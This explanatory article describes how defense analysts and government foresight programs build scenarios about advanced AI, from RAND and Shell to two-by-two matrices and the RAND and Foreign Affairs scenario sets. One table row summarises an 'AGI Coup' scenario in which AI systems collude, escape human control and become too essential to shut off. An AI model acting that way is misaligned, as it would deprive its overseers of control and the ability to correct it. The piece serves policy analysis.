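# How defense analysts build scenarios about advanced AI

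## What a scenario is, and how defense planning came to use them

A scenario is a description of a possible future that planners write to test a decision. It is not a prediction. Planners usually write several together, as a scenario set, to cover different answers to one question. Military analysts in the United States developed the modern form of the method in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and the oil company Shell adopted it around 1970. Defense ministries, intelligence agencies and security think tanks now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence.

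The case for using scenarios rests on what Davis (2012) calls deep uncertainty. Davis, who reviewed two decades of national security work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that grew out of an Air Force project, distinguishes it from normal uncertainty, in which analysts understand a phenomenon well enough to calculate odds, as a poker player does. Under deep uncertainty, they lack confidence in their model of the phenomenon, in the probabilities, or in how to value the outcomes. Advanced AI plausibly involves all three problems. Experts disagree about how progress will unfold, there is no long record from which to estimate probabilities, and governments have not settled what they would count as a good result.

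Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Reports define AGI differently, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing two scenario sets. "AGI by 2030" can be a modest assumption under one definition and an extreme one under another.

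### One decision in five forms

An invented case helps distinguish a scenario from related concepts. Suppose the defense ministry of a country allied with the United States must decide in 2027 whether to build its own secure computing capacity for frontier AI or rely on American suppliers until 2032. Building is slow and expensive, and may leave the ministry with machines that suit the models of 2027 better than those of 2032. Relying on suppliers gives quicker access to the newest systems, but only as long as the suppliers and the American government allow it.

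The ministry's staff could give the minister five different kinds of document. The figures and events in these examples are also invented.

| Kind of paper | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trend projection | A past pattern, extended | The ministry's use of AI computing has doubled every year. At that rate it will be 32 times the 2027 level in 2032. |
| Forecast | A claim about what will happen, often with a probability | There is a 15 percent chance that Washington restricts allied access to frontier AI before the end of 2032. |
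| Threat assessment | A judgment of what an adversary can do and intends | A rival's intelligence service can probably break into a supplier's data centers, and wants the ministry's files. |
| War plan | Instructions for one's own forces in a stated contingency | If a supplier cuts service during a conflict, move intelligence analysis to reserve machines within 48 hours. |
| Scenario | A possible course of events, with its causes | In 2029 a crisis in the Pacific leads Washington to reserve the newest models for its own forces. Allies keep the older ones. The ministry's analysts fall behind, and it starts building in 2030, at a higher price and at the back of the queue for chips. |

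Anyone can check the forecast against events, at least as part of a forecaster's record. The projection gives a rate but no causes. The threat assessment covers only an adversary, so it misses the problem in the last row, which comes from a friend. The war plan takes the emergency as given. Only the scenario puts several parties' choices in order and traces how one leads to the next.

That emphasis goes back to Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who did most to establish the method. *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012), a doctoral thesis on how groups build scenarios, quotes the definition that Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. They described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on causes and decision points, used to answer two questions: how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert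 it or help it along. The second question is the useful one for the ministry because it directs attention to the months before the Pacific crisis, when the ministry might still have negotiated a guarantee of access.

Later writers have used the word more broadly. Some, as Bradfield notes, describe only an end state, such as the world in 2032, without explaining how it came about. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) also counts forecasts with sensitivity testing as scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way, though it concedes that Kahn and Wiener would have objected. The narrower usage serves a defense ministry better, because officials who mistake a scenario for a forecast tend to argue about how likely it is and never discuss what the ministry would do in it.

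*The Use of Scenarios*, a defense of the method from Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded after leaving RAND, treats plausibility as an important part of a good scenario, even though the scenario need not prove accurate. The story must begin from a reasonable version of the present, and its characters must act as real decision-makers might. But the text also warns against keeping to the most probable or conventional course, since many real events look plausible only because they have happened. It acknowledges that scenarios "may do little or nothing" for the possibilities they leave out. A ministry that writes four scenarios about American export policy will be well prepared for that policy, but if the real difficulty turns out to be a shortage of engineers, the exercise may have made matters slightly worse by taking attention away from the shortage.

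### What could happen, and what someone wants or fears

To write an exploratory scenario, the writer starts from the present and works forward to what could happen, without judging whether the result is welcome. Normative scenarios begin with a future that someone wants or fears and describe how it could come about. A defense ministry would use exploratory scenarios to examine how allied access to frontier AI might change by 2032. It would use a normative scenario to examine how it could be running its most sensitive work on its own machines by then, or how it could come to lose all access in the middle of a war. The usual technique for normative scenarios is backcasting, which means working backward from a stated end state to the steps that would lead to it.

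The two kinds have partly separate histories. While Kahn was writing about nuclear war in the 1950s, the French philosopher Gaston Berger founded a center in France to develop positive images of the country's future that could guide public policy. According to Bradfield, Berger assumed that people could create the future and need not treat it as a fixed continuation of the past.

In practice the distinction is not always clear. Bradfield describes a 1980 typology by Ducot and Lubben that splits it into whether the writer reasons forward or backward and whether the writer's values enter the story. A writer can reason forward from the present and still fill the scenario with hopes. Bradfield also remarks that users seldom seem to consider which type they need, or why. If the ministry's computing directorate doesn't consider this, it could write an "exploratory" set in which the only pleasant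 future has a national data center, and so end up arguing for a budget.

### From focal question to signposts

Published versions of the method run from five steps to twelve or more, according to Bradfield, but most of them share a common order.

Building scenarios begins with a focal question, the decision or uncertainty that the scenarios have to inform. Bradfield gives the most detail on the version by the scenario practitioner Kees van der Heijden. In that version, the team interviews the decision-makers or gathers them to find out what worries them, and then decides how far ahead to look. The ministry already has its question, and its horizon year is 2032.

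Next the team lists drivers, the forces it expects to shape the future. For the ministry these might include the cost of computing, the rivalry between the United States and China, the supply of electricity and the willingness of American firms to install their models on foreign government premises. The team groups related drivers and sorts the groups by importance and predictability. Some important drivers are fairly predictable. Pierre Wack, the planner who brought scenarios to Shell, held that a team should spend considerable effort on these "predetermined" elements, whose outcomes are more or less inevitable because the causes are already in motion. They belong in every scenario. A driver that matters greatly but whose direction is unknown is a critical uncertainty, and these uncertainties make the scenarios differ from one another.

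The method depends most on judgment when planners cut a long list of drivers to a few critical uncertainties. Van der Heijden and his colleagues regard this step as difficult and controversial, partly because a group can easily discard the subjects it knows least about. A ministry team of procurement officers and software engineers may not even put American domestic politics on the list.

The team then chooses a structure, the rule that separates the scenarios from one another. The most common structure is a matrix of four futures, made by crossing two critical uncertainties. Next, the team writes a narrative for each future, in which it must explain how the world gets there from 2027.

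The exercise does not return to the decision until the implications step, when the team examines how each option, building or relying on suppliers, fares in each scenario. Davis illustrates the reasoning with two strategies that both succeed in the standard case. One fails across much of the remaining range of conditions, while the other still has a chance in most of it. An analysis of the standard case alone would not distinguish them. The ministry may find that relying on suppliers is the better choice in the future it expects but a very bad one in two others, and that a small national facility with room to expand is no one's first choice but is tolerable in every scenario.

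Finally, signposts are observable events that would suggest the world is moving toward one scenario. An American rule that gave domestic users priority access to new models would be a signpost for the Pacific story above. Davis recommends that planners work out in advance which adaptations they may need and which signals should trigger them. Choosing the signals is harder, because a signpost that gives six months' notice is of little use to a ministry that takes three years to build what it needs.

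### RAND, Shell and intuitive logics

The word "scenario" came from the cinema. Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) credits Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also worked for RAND, with giving his colleagues there an old Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film. Military gamers already had a similar term, the "general situation", which in Prussian wargames of the early nineteenth century was the opening background that both sides would know. OPAnalytics reports that by 1966 a US Naval War College manual described "scenario" as coming into use alongside or in place of the older phrase.

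After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense had to choose which weapons to fund years before any of them would be ready. According to Bradfield, it did not know whether the development work would succeed, what the political situation would be when the weapons arrived, or what other countries would have built by then. The ministry seems to face much the same unknowns with computing capacity. The Department of Defense wanted a way to pool expert opinion, which led RAND to invent the Delphi panel, and a way to simulate future conditions and try out policies in them, which led RAND to scenarios.

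Kahn began with scenarios for an air defense early-warning system. He came to believe that military planning rested on wishful thinking, and he tried to show this by writing scenarios of accidental nuclear war. Most of this work stayed secret until he published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. The following year he founded the Hudson Institute and turned to social forecasting and public policy. *The Year 2000*, his 1967 book with Wiener, brought the method to a civilian audience.

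Shell turned to scenarios after becoming disappointed with forecasts. It had introduced a computerized forecasting system in 1965 and, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Case study*, abandoned it in the early 1970s. An internal study begun in 1967 concluded that the oil industry could not keep expanding at its usual rate even until 1985. Wack, then a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and tried the technique on France. Shell learned nothing new from his first attempt. A later set of scenarios, which described a coming scarcity of oil and a sharp rise in price, reached senior executives by mid-1971 according to Harvard Business Review (2013), or in 1972 according to Bradfield. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and oil prices rose sharply.

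Shell (2013), in its own history of the episode, maintains that its decision-makers were mentally prepared for the crisis because they had already imagined it. This is the field's most famous success, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it is a single case and Shell, which benefits from the story, is also one of its main narrators. strategy+business agrees that the energy-crisis scenarios helped Shell prosper more than its rivals, but adds that the company often seemed to ignore its other scenarios' warnings and made some very costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s. The scenarios are also an odd proof of the method, since people remember them because they came true, while Harvard Business Review insists that Shell's practice was never really about prediction.

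The fame still encouraged companies to use scenarios. Surveys that Bradfield cites found that the number of American companies using them doubled in the two years after the 1973 crisis and more than doubled again between 1977 and 1981. By then, 46 percent of the thousand largest industrial firms reported using them. The approach that spread most widely came from Shell, the research institute SRI and a consultancy called Global Business Network, and is usually called the "intuitive logics" school. Its practitioners rely on a group's judgment about causes, while rival schools adjust statistical trends or compute the probabilities of events. The "logics" are the framework that distinguishes the scenarios from one another. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) calls the technique excellent but its dominance unfortunate, because most practitioners do not know that more than two dozen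 others exist.

### Fast technology and a slow method

The companies that adopted scenarios in the 1970s were mostly large and capital-intensive, in industries such as oil, chemicals and power generation, and they tended to plan at least ten years ahead. The method suited them because their plants lasted so long. A refinery takes years to build and decades to wear out, so a planner in 1972 could treat much about 1980 as predetermined.

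Frontier AI offers less of that. Between 2020 and 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), they conclude that the pace of progress makes it very hard for experts and non-experts alike to form an overall picture, and that governments will keep catching up with the effects of the last generation of systems unless they regulate the pace or invest in anticipating what comes next. These conclusions are the reflections of three facilitators, based on experience rather than measurement. The facilitators also admit that after years of rehearsing rapid progress, they were still unprepared for their own gut reactions when it arrived in a product with little warning.

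Scenario teams risk working too fast or too slowly. Bradfield, who watched groups of business students go through the whole process, warns that compressing it is likely to produce superficial scenarios that do little more than combine things everybody already knew. But if a team takes its time, the systems it studied may be out of date before the minister reads the result. Data centers, power lines and alliances change over years, while models and their prices can change within months, and the ministry's focal question involves both kinds of driver. Its team could reasonably build the long narratives on the slow drivers and plan to revise the rest every few months. Davis argues for this sort of revision in general, because strategies change over time whether or not anyone planned for it, and he would also have the ministry keep some spare capacity for surprises that no scenario contained.

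## Government trend reports and how AI entered their lists of drivers

A scenario team can take many of its drivers from the long reports that several governments publish on the trends they expect to shape the world. The best known is Global Trends, which the National Intelligence Council issued roughly every four years from 1997 to 2021. The council produces joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies and is overseen by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose page *Download the Book* lists seven editions. The British equivalent, the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), is also in its seventh edition and looks ahead to 2055. NATO's Allied Command Transformation writes a Strategic Foresight Analysis to support the alliance's long-term military planning. The institutions of the European Union run a joint foresight system called ESPAS,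 whose *Global Trends to 2030* (2019) covers similar trends for civilian policy.

How these programs treat AI affects scenario work far beyond their own reports. A team that starts from a borrowed list of drivers will probably choose its critical uncertainties from that list, so a force that the list omits, or includes only under a broader heading, is unlikely to distinguish one scenario from another.

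### From scanning to clearance

The work begins with scanning, which means collecting data, research and early signs of change across many subjects. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreword* to the 2021 edition describes how the staff reread earlier editions for lessons, then gathered data, commissioned papers and consulted people ranging from high school students in Washington to business leaders in Asia.

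The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* thank the Brookings Institution, RAND and other research bodies for commissioned work, and nearly forty scholars, most of them specialists in international relations, for help over three years of research. They name no developer of frontier AI. The industry was not absent, since the council consulted unnamed "technology leaders" before choosing which technologies to examine, according to *Global Trends 2040*. But a process with these participants would probably be stronger on alliances than on machine learning.

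The staff then groups what it has collected. The British team placed 22 trends under six drivers. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) instead separated "megatrends", which would probably occur in any scenario, from "game-changers", whose direction was much less certain. Wack drew a similar distinction at Shell between predetermined elements and uncertainties.

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) set out seven drivers: demographics, natural resources and the environment, science and technology, the global economy, governance, conflict, and the role of the United States. It emphasized those with "staying power". For population and resources, the council mostly extrapolated existing trends and had fairly high confidence in the results. For technology, it distilled expert opinion and warned readers that these judgments were more speculative.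 By 2021, confidence had become a reason for choosing a subject. The council selected demographics, the environment, economics and technology as its "structural forces" partly because it could make projections about them with reasonable confidence.

The last steps are drafting and clearance. The 2000 edition took about fifteen months from start to publication. Its authors discussed the draft with outside experts, and it was approved by the National Foreign Intelligence Board, a committee of agency heads. The process was looser for the 2021 edition, which the council presented as its own perspective and not as the agencies' coordinated view, although officers from several agencies had attended workshops, reviewed drafts and written some of the content. The incoming Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, still reviewed the report before it went to the president and Congress (Gale,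 2021, *The NIC's Global Trends 2040 Report*). The British ministry also states that its findings are not government policy. Such disclaimers give authors some room to write things their governments would not endorse, but an official can still stop publication.

### AI in successive editions

The fifth edition of the British series included automation among its themes. The Ministry of Defence announced that edition in *MOD identifies future strategic trends*, under the coalition government of 2010 to 2015. The table lists it with five other editions.

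| Program and edition | Published | Place of technology and AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, to 2015 | 2000 | Science and technology is one of seven drivers. Its section covers information technology, biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology, and does not name AI. |
| National Intelligence Council, to 2030 | 2012 | The impact of new technologies is one of six game-changers. |
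| Ministry of Defence, to 2045 | 2014 | Automation is a theme, alongside health, education, transport and others. |
| ESPAS, to 2030 | 2019 | "Technology will sprint ahead" is one of several "catalysts", and the management of new technologies is one of several policy questions. |
| National Intelligence Council, to 2040 | 2021 | Technology is one of four structural forces. AI is one of three technologies with a section of its own. |
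| Ministry of Defence, to 2055 | 2024 | Growing dependence on automation and AI is one of 22 trends. |

AI becomes more prominent over these editions, but none lists it as a top-level driver. It appears as part of technology, or as a trend in how much societies use it.

The American series also changed how it classified technology. In 2012 the council treated it as an open and hopeful question, asking whether breakthroughs would arrive in time to raise productivity and relieve the strains of population growth, urbanization and climate change. The danger in that framing was that technology would come too late, though the same edition also worried elsewhere that small groups would gain access to cyber and biological weapons. Nine years later the council placed technology with demographics among the structural forces, which the National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*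 describes as "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data". The older category arguably suited AI better, because nobody knew the technology's direction, and the 2021 technology chapter itself opens by conceding that timelines are uncertain and the path from basic science to application is hard to discern.

That chapter gives AI more space than its place in the outline suggests. It predicts that AI will transform almost all industries, disrupt the world's labor force, strengthen surveillance and give strong advantages to countries that build it into their armed forces. It also describes a risk of unintended military escalation. Although these effects span the economy, government and war, AI appears under technology, between discussions of shrinking development times and new materials.

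AGI appears there too. The council defined it as a system that may "match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity". A chart of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060 classes antilock brakes, spam filters, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles as narrow AI. AGI sits above them, with a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear". The only mention of loss of control is the phrase "runaway AI" in the chapter's final paragraph. That paragraph groups it with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as "anthropomorphic" risks, presumably a slip for anthropogenic, and classes them all as low-probability, high-impact events.

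As the council summarizes them, the five scenarios at the end of the 2021 report differ on other questions: whether democracies revive, whether international rules hold, how the United States and China get along, whether the world splits into blocs, and whether a food catastrophe forces governments to cooperate. Technology helps the democracies in one scenario and the great powers compete over it in another, but no summary mentions AI. The 2012 scenarios had at least included one called "Nonstate World", in which new technologies helped nonstate actors take the lead on global problems.

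The British wording from 2024 is narrower in another way, because it covers only the users of AI. The Ministry of Defence wrote, "Societies and economies will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". For the invented defense ministry from the previous section, which must decide whether to build its own computing capacity, this is good evidence that its demand will grow, but it doesn't show who will control the supply. ESPAS ended its 2019 report with only two scenarios for 2030, which differ in whether Europe has the political will to act.

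A team that finds the same drivers in several of these reports should be careful about treating the agreement as confirmation, because the programs read and advise one another. In 2012 the American council encouraged other governments to develop their own trend reports, and it later thanked the British team, ESPAS and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures for their exchanges over the 2021 edition. Several nations now take part in the British program, according to Pacific Forum's *Navigating a more dangerous and uncertain future*.

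### Why slow trends do well

When many agencies have to agree on a list of drivers, those that all of them consider important have an advantage over those that only a few do. Suppose five agencies each rank ten drivers by importance. All five put population aging second. One, whose staff follows AI closely, ranks a sudden jump in AI capability first, and the other four rank it ninth. Aging averages 2, and the jump averages 7.4. If the report has space for six drivers, aging goes in and the jump does not, even though one agency thought it the most important. Readers who see only the averages can't tell that the agencies disagreed about the jump more than any other driver. Real programs rely more on discussion and redrafting than on votes, but the effect is probably similar when a staff condenses many views into one text.

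Evidence matters as well as votes. A demographer can show a skeptical colleague the birth figures, and everyone who will be sixty in 2040 could already be counted in 2021. Inside Defense's *New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts* quotes the council calling demographic shifts "the most certain trends" of the next twenty years. An analyst who expects an abrupt advance in AI has no comparable data to show. The requirement to project with confidence would keep that advance in the margins even if a single agency wrote the whole report, so committees are only partly to blame.

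People close to the series have noticed the pattern. Before the 2012 edition, the council commissioned an academic review of the first four. The reviewers found that the reports usually got the direction of change right but tended toward "underestimation of the rates of change". They also thought the word "trends" in the title suggested more continuity than change, and recommended more attention to crises and more use of wargames and simulations. In a commentary for the consulting firm SMA, a former chair of the council wrote that the 2000 edition had done fairly well, but with "too much straight-line projection". He thought the 2021 edition, too, would have been richer if it had examined some wild cards, meaning unlikely events with large effects.

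Private firms get less attention than their importance to AI would justify. The council's 2021 report does say that large technology companies increasingly rival or surpass some states in resources and influence, and that corporate and national interests "do not naturally align", but it discusses the companies as a class with growing power. A particular company's decision to hold back a model, raise its prices or refuse a military customer is not a trend, even if there is plenty of data on past decisions. Such a decision could matter more to the invented ministry than anything in the demographic chapter. The largest American AI developers are probably also an awkward subject for American intelligence agencies, which exist mainly to study foreign powers.

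### The end of Global Trends

The edition due in 2025 never came out. On August 20 of that year, ODNI (2025) announced a reorganization under Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. The reorganization abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that wrote Global Trends. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and found that it violated professional standards of analysis in order to "propagate a political agenda" contrary to the president's priorities. The fact sheet also directs IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, toward near-term problems and away from long-term concepts of uncertain relevance.

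Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* adds that former officials told the New York Times the obstacle was the draft's treatment of climate change. Without a published draft, outsiders cannot check either account. The episode shows that a new government can use the clearance step to remove a driver it dislikes, or the whole list, even after scanning, consultation and ranking. A revival would be slow because a new team would have to collect the material again.

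The National Intelligence Council itself survived. It prepared ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (March 2026), which gives AI its own heading under "Technological Challenges", next to quantum computing. But that assessment deals mainly with threats over the next year, and the American intelligence agencies have no current public document that looks ahead twenty years. The invented ministry's horizon of 2032 falls between those two timescales.

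### A report every few years

The latest American edition is more than five years old. It came out twenty months before ChatGPT, and some of the research behind it was older still. The latest British edition dates from September 2024. It was the seventh in 21 years, or about one every three and a half years, so if that pace holds, the next will not arrive before 2028. In 2025 and 2026 the leading AI developers were releasing new flagship models every few months, so a single edition has to serve through many generations of the technology it describes. The American edition acknowledged this difficulty in 2021, noting that the time needed to develop, deploy and retire a technology was shrinking from decades to years, "and sometimes faster".

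Organizations that attempt less can publish more often. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys experts every year about the next decade. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, reports the answers of 447 people surveyed the previous November and December. The futures they considered included AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. The sample is one limitation, since roughly three-quarters of the respondents were men and a similar share were over fifty. The survey also collects expectations without working out how one development would lead to another, so it is a useful supplement to a trend report but can't replace one.

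The programs never set out to track a technology, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that they are slow. The American council designed Global Trends as a framework for officials early in each administration, and the report says it deliberately gives less space to near-term issues and crises. In 2000 the council's chairman wanted policymakers to think "beyond their inboxes". The British report provides background for defense reviews that come every four or five years, and the Ministry of Defence addresses it to long-term planners across government. These readers benefit from a shared baseline, because if the army and the finance ministry start from the same account of population, energy and trade, they can spend their meetings on what they disagree about.

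The defense works well for drivers that AI will barely affect over the period, such as the number of people of military age in 2040, but less well for those that AI may change. The 2021 report predicted that AI would transform almost every industry, so a long-term projection of employment or growth depends on an assumption about how fast AI will advance. If the baseline leaves that assumption unstated, it is still there, usually as gradual progress, and every scenario built on the baseline shares it. The invented ministry could sensibly take its population and energy figures from the British report. For employment, military balance and supplier behavior, it would do better to ask what pace of AI progress the figures assume, and to list that pace as a separate uncertainty.

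## The two-axis matrix

Once a team has listed the pace of AI progress as a separate uncertainty, it usually builds scenarios by pairing it with a second critical uncertainty in a two-by-two matrix. Each uncertainty becomes an axis with a named position, or pole, at each end, and each of the four cells describes one future.

*The current state of scenario development* credits the two-axis matrix to Wack and cites a description of it as the "gold standard of corporate scenario generation". In *Scenarios*, Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012) credit a different planner, Ogilvy.

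### A matrix for the ministry

The invented ministry still has to choose between building its own computing capacity and relying on suppliers. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* gives the standard rule for choosing axes, which is to take the two drivers that are most important and most uncertain. The ministry's team therefore scores each driver from 1 to 5 for importance and for uncertainty, then multiplies the two scores.

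| Driver | Impact on the decision | Uncertainty to 2032 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of frontier AI progress | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Which state leads in frontier AI | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| American policy on allied access | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Cost of computing | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Electricity supply at home | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The top score is easy to defend. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops. He writes that superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) could arrive within three to five years if bigger models and more computing keep producing predictable gains.

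The choice of the second axis is much closer. The team gave American access policy a 3 for uncertainty because most of its members consider Washington a reliable ally. A 4 would have tied it with the leading state, and a more suspicious team would have built a different matrix.

Next the team names the poles of each axis. *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios*, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), recommends clear and specific extremes, but its own example combines speed and fairness on one axis, which runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" of AI to "Slow, uneven adoption". That leaves no place for adoption that is rapid and uneven, which is a plausible future.

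The ministry's team defines its poles by observable outcomes. Progress is fast if frontier systems can run a year-long engineering project without supervision before the end of 2029, and slow if they still can't at the end of 2032. A system that reaches the threshold in 2031 fits neither pole, but the team accepts that gap because it wants the stories to contrast. The leading state is the home of whoever has the most capable system at the end of 2032, and the team considers only the United States and China.

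Teams often choose the axes quickly, although the choice shapes everything that follows. *Scenarios*, a British government worksheet for workshop leaders, allows 45 to 60 minutes for developing the axes, after an earlier workshop on drivers.

The team then writes a story for each cell and gives it a name:

- **Priority Customers (fast, American lead).** An American developer crosses the threshold in 2028. Washington fears theft, keeps the new systems on American soil and serves its own forces first. Allies get older models.
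- **Buyer's Market (slow, American lead).** Progress slows in 2029. Several American firms end up selling much the same product, and they cut prices to keep their government customers.
- **Catching Up (fast, Chinese lead).** A Chinese developer gets there first. Washington directs American computing capacity into a national effort to close the gap, and suppliers cancel their foreign contracts.
- **Second Best (slow, Chinese lead).** Chinese developers pull ahead through steady engineering. The ministry can't trust their systems with secret work, but American firms are losing customers elsewhere and treat allied governments well.

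To test the decision, the team lists its options against the scenarios. Wright uses a grid with the scenarios across the top and the options, including the organization's current approach, down the side.

| Option | Priority Customers | Buyer's Market | Catching Up | Second Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full scale | Fair: the machines age, but they keep running | Poor: suppliers would have been cheaper | Good: service continues when suppliers cancel | Poor: suppliers would have been cheaper |
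| Rely on suppliers | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |
| Build small, with room to expand | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Relying on suppliers works in both slow futures and fails in both fast ones, whichever state leads. For that option, the second axis adds two scenarios but very little information. A team that notices this should be willing to try a different axis, though few people will want to after a day of workshops. The leading state matters more for the option of building at full scale, which is clearly best only in Catching Up.

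### RAND's eight scenarios

RAND researchers have published two sets of scenarios about AI and world power, the second of which adds an axis. The first, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), sorts four futures only by who controls the development of AI. In one, American companies continue to lead with little regulation. In another, the US government takes over development. In a third, Chinese organizations announce a surprise breakthrough. In the last, governments, companies and universities work together in an international consortium.

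In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues replaced that question with two axes. The first, how centralized AGI development is, has two positions, and the second, the geopolitical outcome, has four. The team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, presented them to 26 interviewees (mostly AI experts), and revised them into the eight below. They assumed that AGI is possible and would be transformative.

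| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| AGI strengthens the United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads.** Developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips. | **The New '90s.** AI favors attackers, so the US government takes direct control of development, in partnership with American companies. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind. |
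| AGI strengthens US adversaries | **Cold War 2.** The United States and China build roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. | **Authoritarian Advantage.** AGI suits centralized regimes. China spreads its influence through surveillance technology and investment, while the United States struggles with unemployment and unrest. |
| AGI weakens both | **The Wild Frontier.** AGI is cheap to build and easy to copy. Companies, criminals and radicals all have it, and states can't keep up. | **The AGI Coup.** Poorly safeguarded AGI systems cooperate with one another, escape human control and become too essential to turn off. |
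| AGI development halts | **The Corked Bottle.** A serious accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which the United States and China both sign and both evade. | **Mushroom Cloud Computing.** China fears falling behind permanently and takes drastic action, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. |

Pavel and colleagues looked for the futures with the greatest impact rather than the most likely ones, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can call for a response.

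The second axis is unusual because it records outcomes rather than a driver. A race among several developers, which is a single position on the first axis, ends well for Washington in one scenario, badly in another and chaotically in a third. The causes of these differences appear in the assumptions that Pavel and colleagues list for each scenario, in keeping with a RAND technique called assumption-based planning. They include how much AGI costs to build, whether it favors attack or defense, whether it suits authoritarian governments and whether its developers can control it. The matrix does not vary these causes systematically.

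An outcome axis is a poor basis for testing a decision because it assumes the result the test is meant to find. If the ministry had labeled the ends of one axis "good access to American AI" and "poor access to American AI", it would have learned only that relying on suppliers works when access is good.

Pavel and colleagues, however, wanted to broaden policymakers' thinking, and they attached no specific recommendations to the assumptions behind each story. An outcome axis suits that purpose because writers have to explain how their own side, or every state, could lose. The axis has four positions partly because their interviewees disliked a simple choice between the United States winning and losing. Pavel and colleagues also considered a fifth position, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense, but they included it in the first two. An allied ministry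 might have preferred a separate scenario for it.

Some of the stories fit their cells badly. The AGI Coup is in the row for one leading actor, yet it begins with several companies racing one another. The Corked Bottle is supposed to show development halting, but both great powers keep funding it. Perhaps the team started with stories it considered important and then found cells for them, which would be reasonable but reverses the textbook order.

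The structure also weakens the support for one of the conclusions. Pavel and colleagues call centralization "perhaps the most crucial factor" and present this as a finding from both the scenarios and the interviews. The interviews are evidence of what those experts thought, but the scenarios add no further support because the team had already sorted them by centralization.

### Eight worlds in Foreign Affairs

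A newer set of scenarios uses drivers throughout. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, *Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) crosses three questions, each with two possible answers. Sullivan is the former official who defended Global Trends, and Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government.

The first question is whether AI will progress to superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that it reaches limits for a time and is much better at some tasks than others. The second is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, for example by stealing it or by training a cheaper model to imitate a better one. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on spreading and applying AI, expecting that it can imitate later.

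| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | **World One.** A contest between an arms race and a space race. Washington might consider a second Manhattan Project. | **World Two.** The United States stands alone at the frontier. It can slow down for safety, but has to earn other countries' trust. |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | **World Three.** Superintelligence spreads widely. Washington works on resilience more than containment. | **World Four.** The United States has a brief lead, which it could use to block others or to strengthen its defenses. |
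| Bounded AI, hard to copy | **World Five.** A grinding innovation race, in which misuse is a bigger worry than loss of control. | **World Six.** A comfortable American lead, with time to work on safety and to share the gains widely. |
| Bounded AI, easy to copy | **World Seven.** A race to spread AI systems abroad. Openly releasing safe versions may be the better policy. | **World Eight.** AI resembles earlier technologies, and the contest is over deployment, as it was with 5G. |

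A third axis makes a set of scenarios harder to use. FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty*, a practitioners' guide, notes that three uncertainties make a volume instead of a square, and that workshop participants have trouble holding it in their heads. Readers of Sullivan and Feldman's article can look back at the list, so they probably have less trouble than a room of officials would.

Sullivan and Feldman are more explicit than Pavel and colleagues about how to use the result. They want officials to choose the world they consider most likely as a base case and test every major proposal against it. Officials should then guard against the worst worlds, even those that seem unlikely, and look for policies that work in several worlds or that a government could reverse. The government should have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for signposts along the axes, such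 as how quickly rivals reproduce a new capability.

Under this kind of test, export controls on chips range from essential to possibly harmful, even though the goal stays the same. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as enforcement allows in World One, and they still consider them valuable in World Five. In World Three, the value of the controls depends on why copying is easy. They are nearly useless if China has developed its own alternative to American computing hardware, but they still buy time if Chinese developers rely on theft or imitation. In World Seven, the controls bring less benefit and could, in extreme cases, hold back the spread of American systems.

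China is racing in all four of those worlds. Sullivan and Feldman do not discuss export controls in the four worlds where China is not racing, so an official whose base case is World Six gets no guidance on one of the main questions in American AI policy. They understandably did not fill in every cell for every option, since the work is tedious, but analysts need to do it to test policies against the scenarios.

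### When the axes move together

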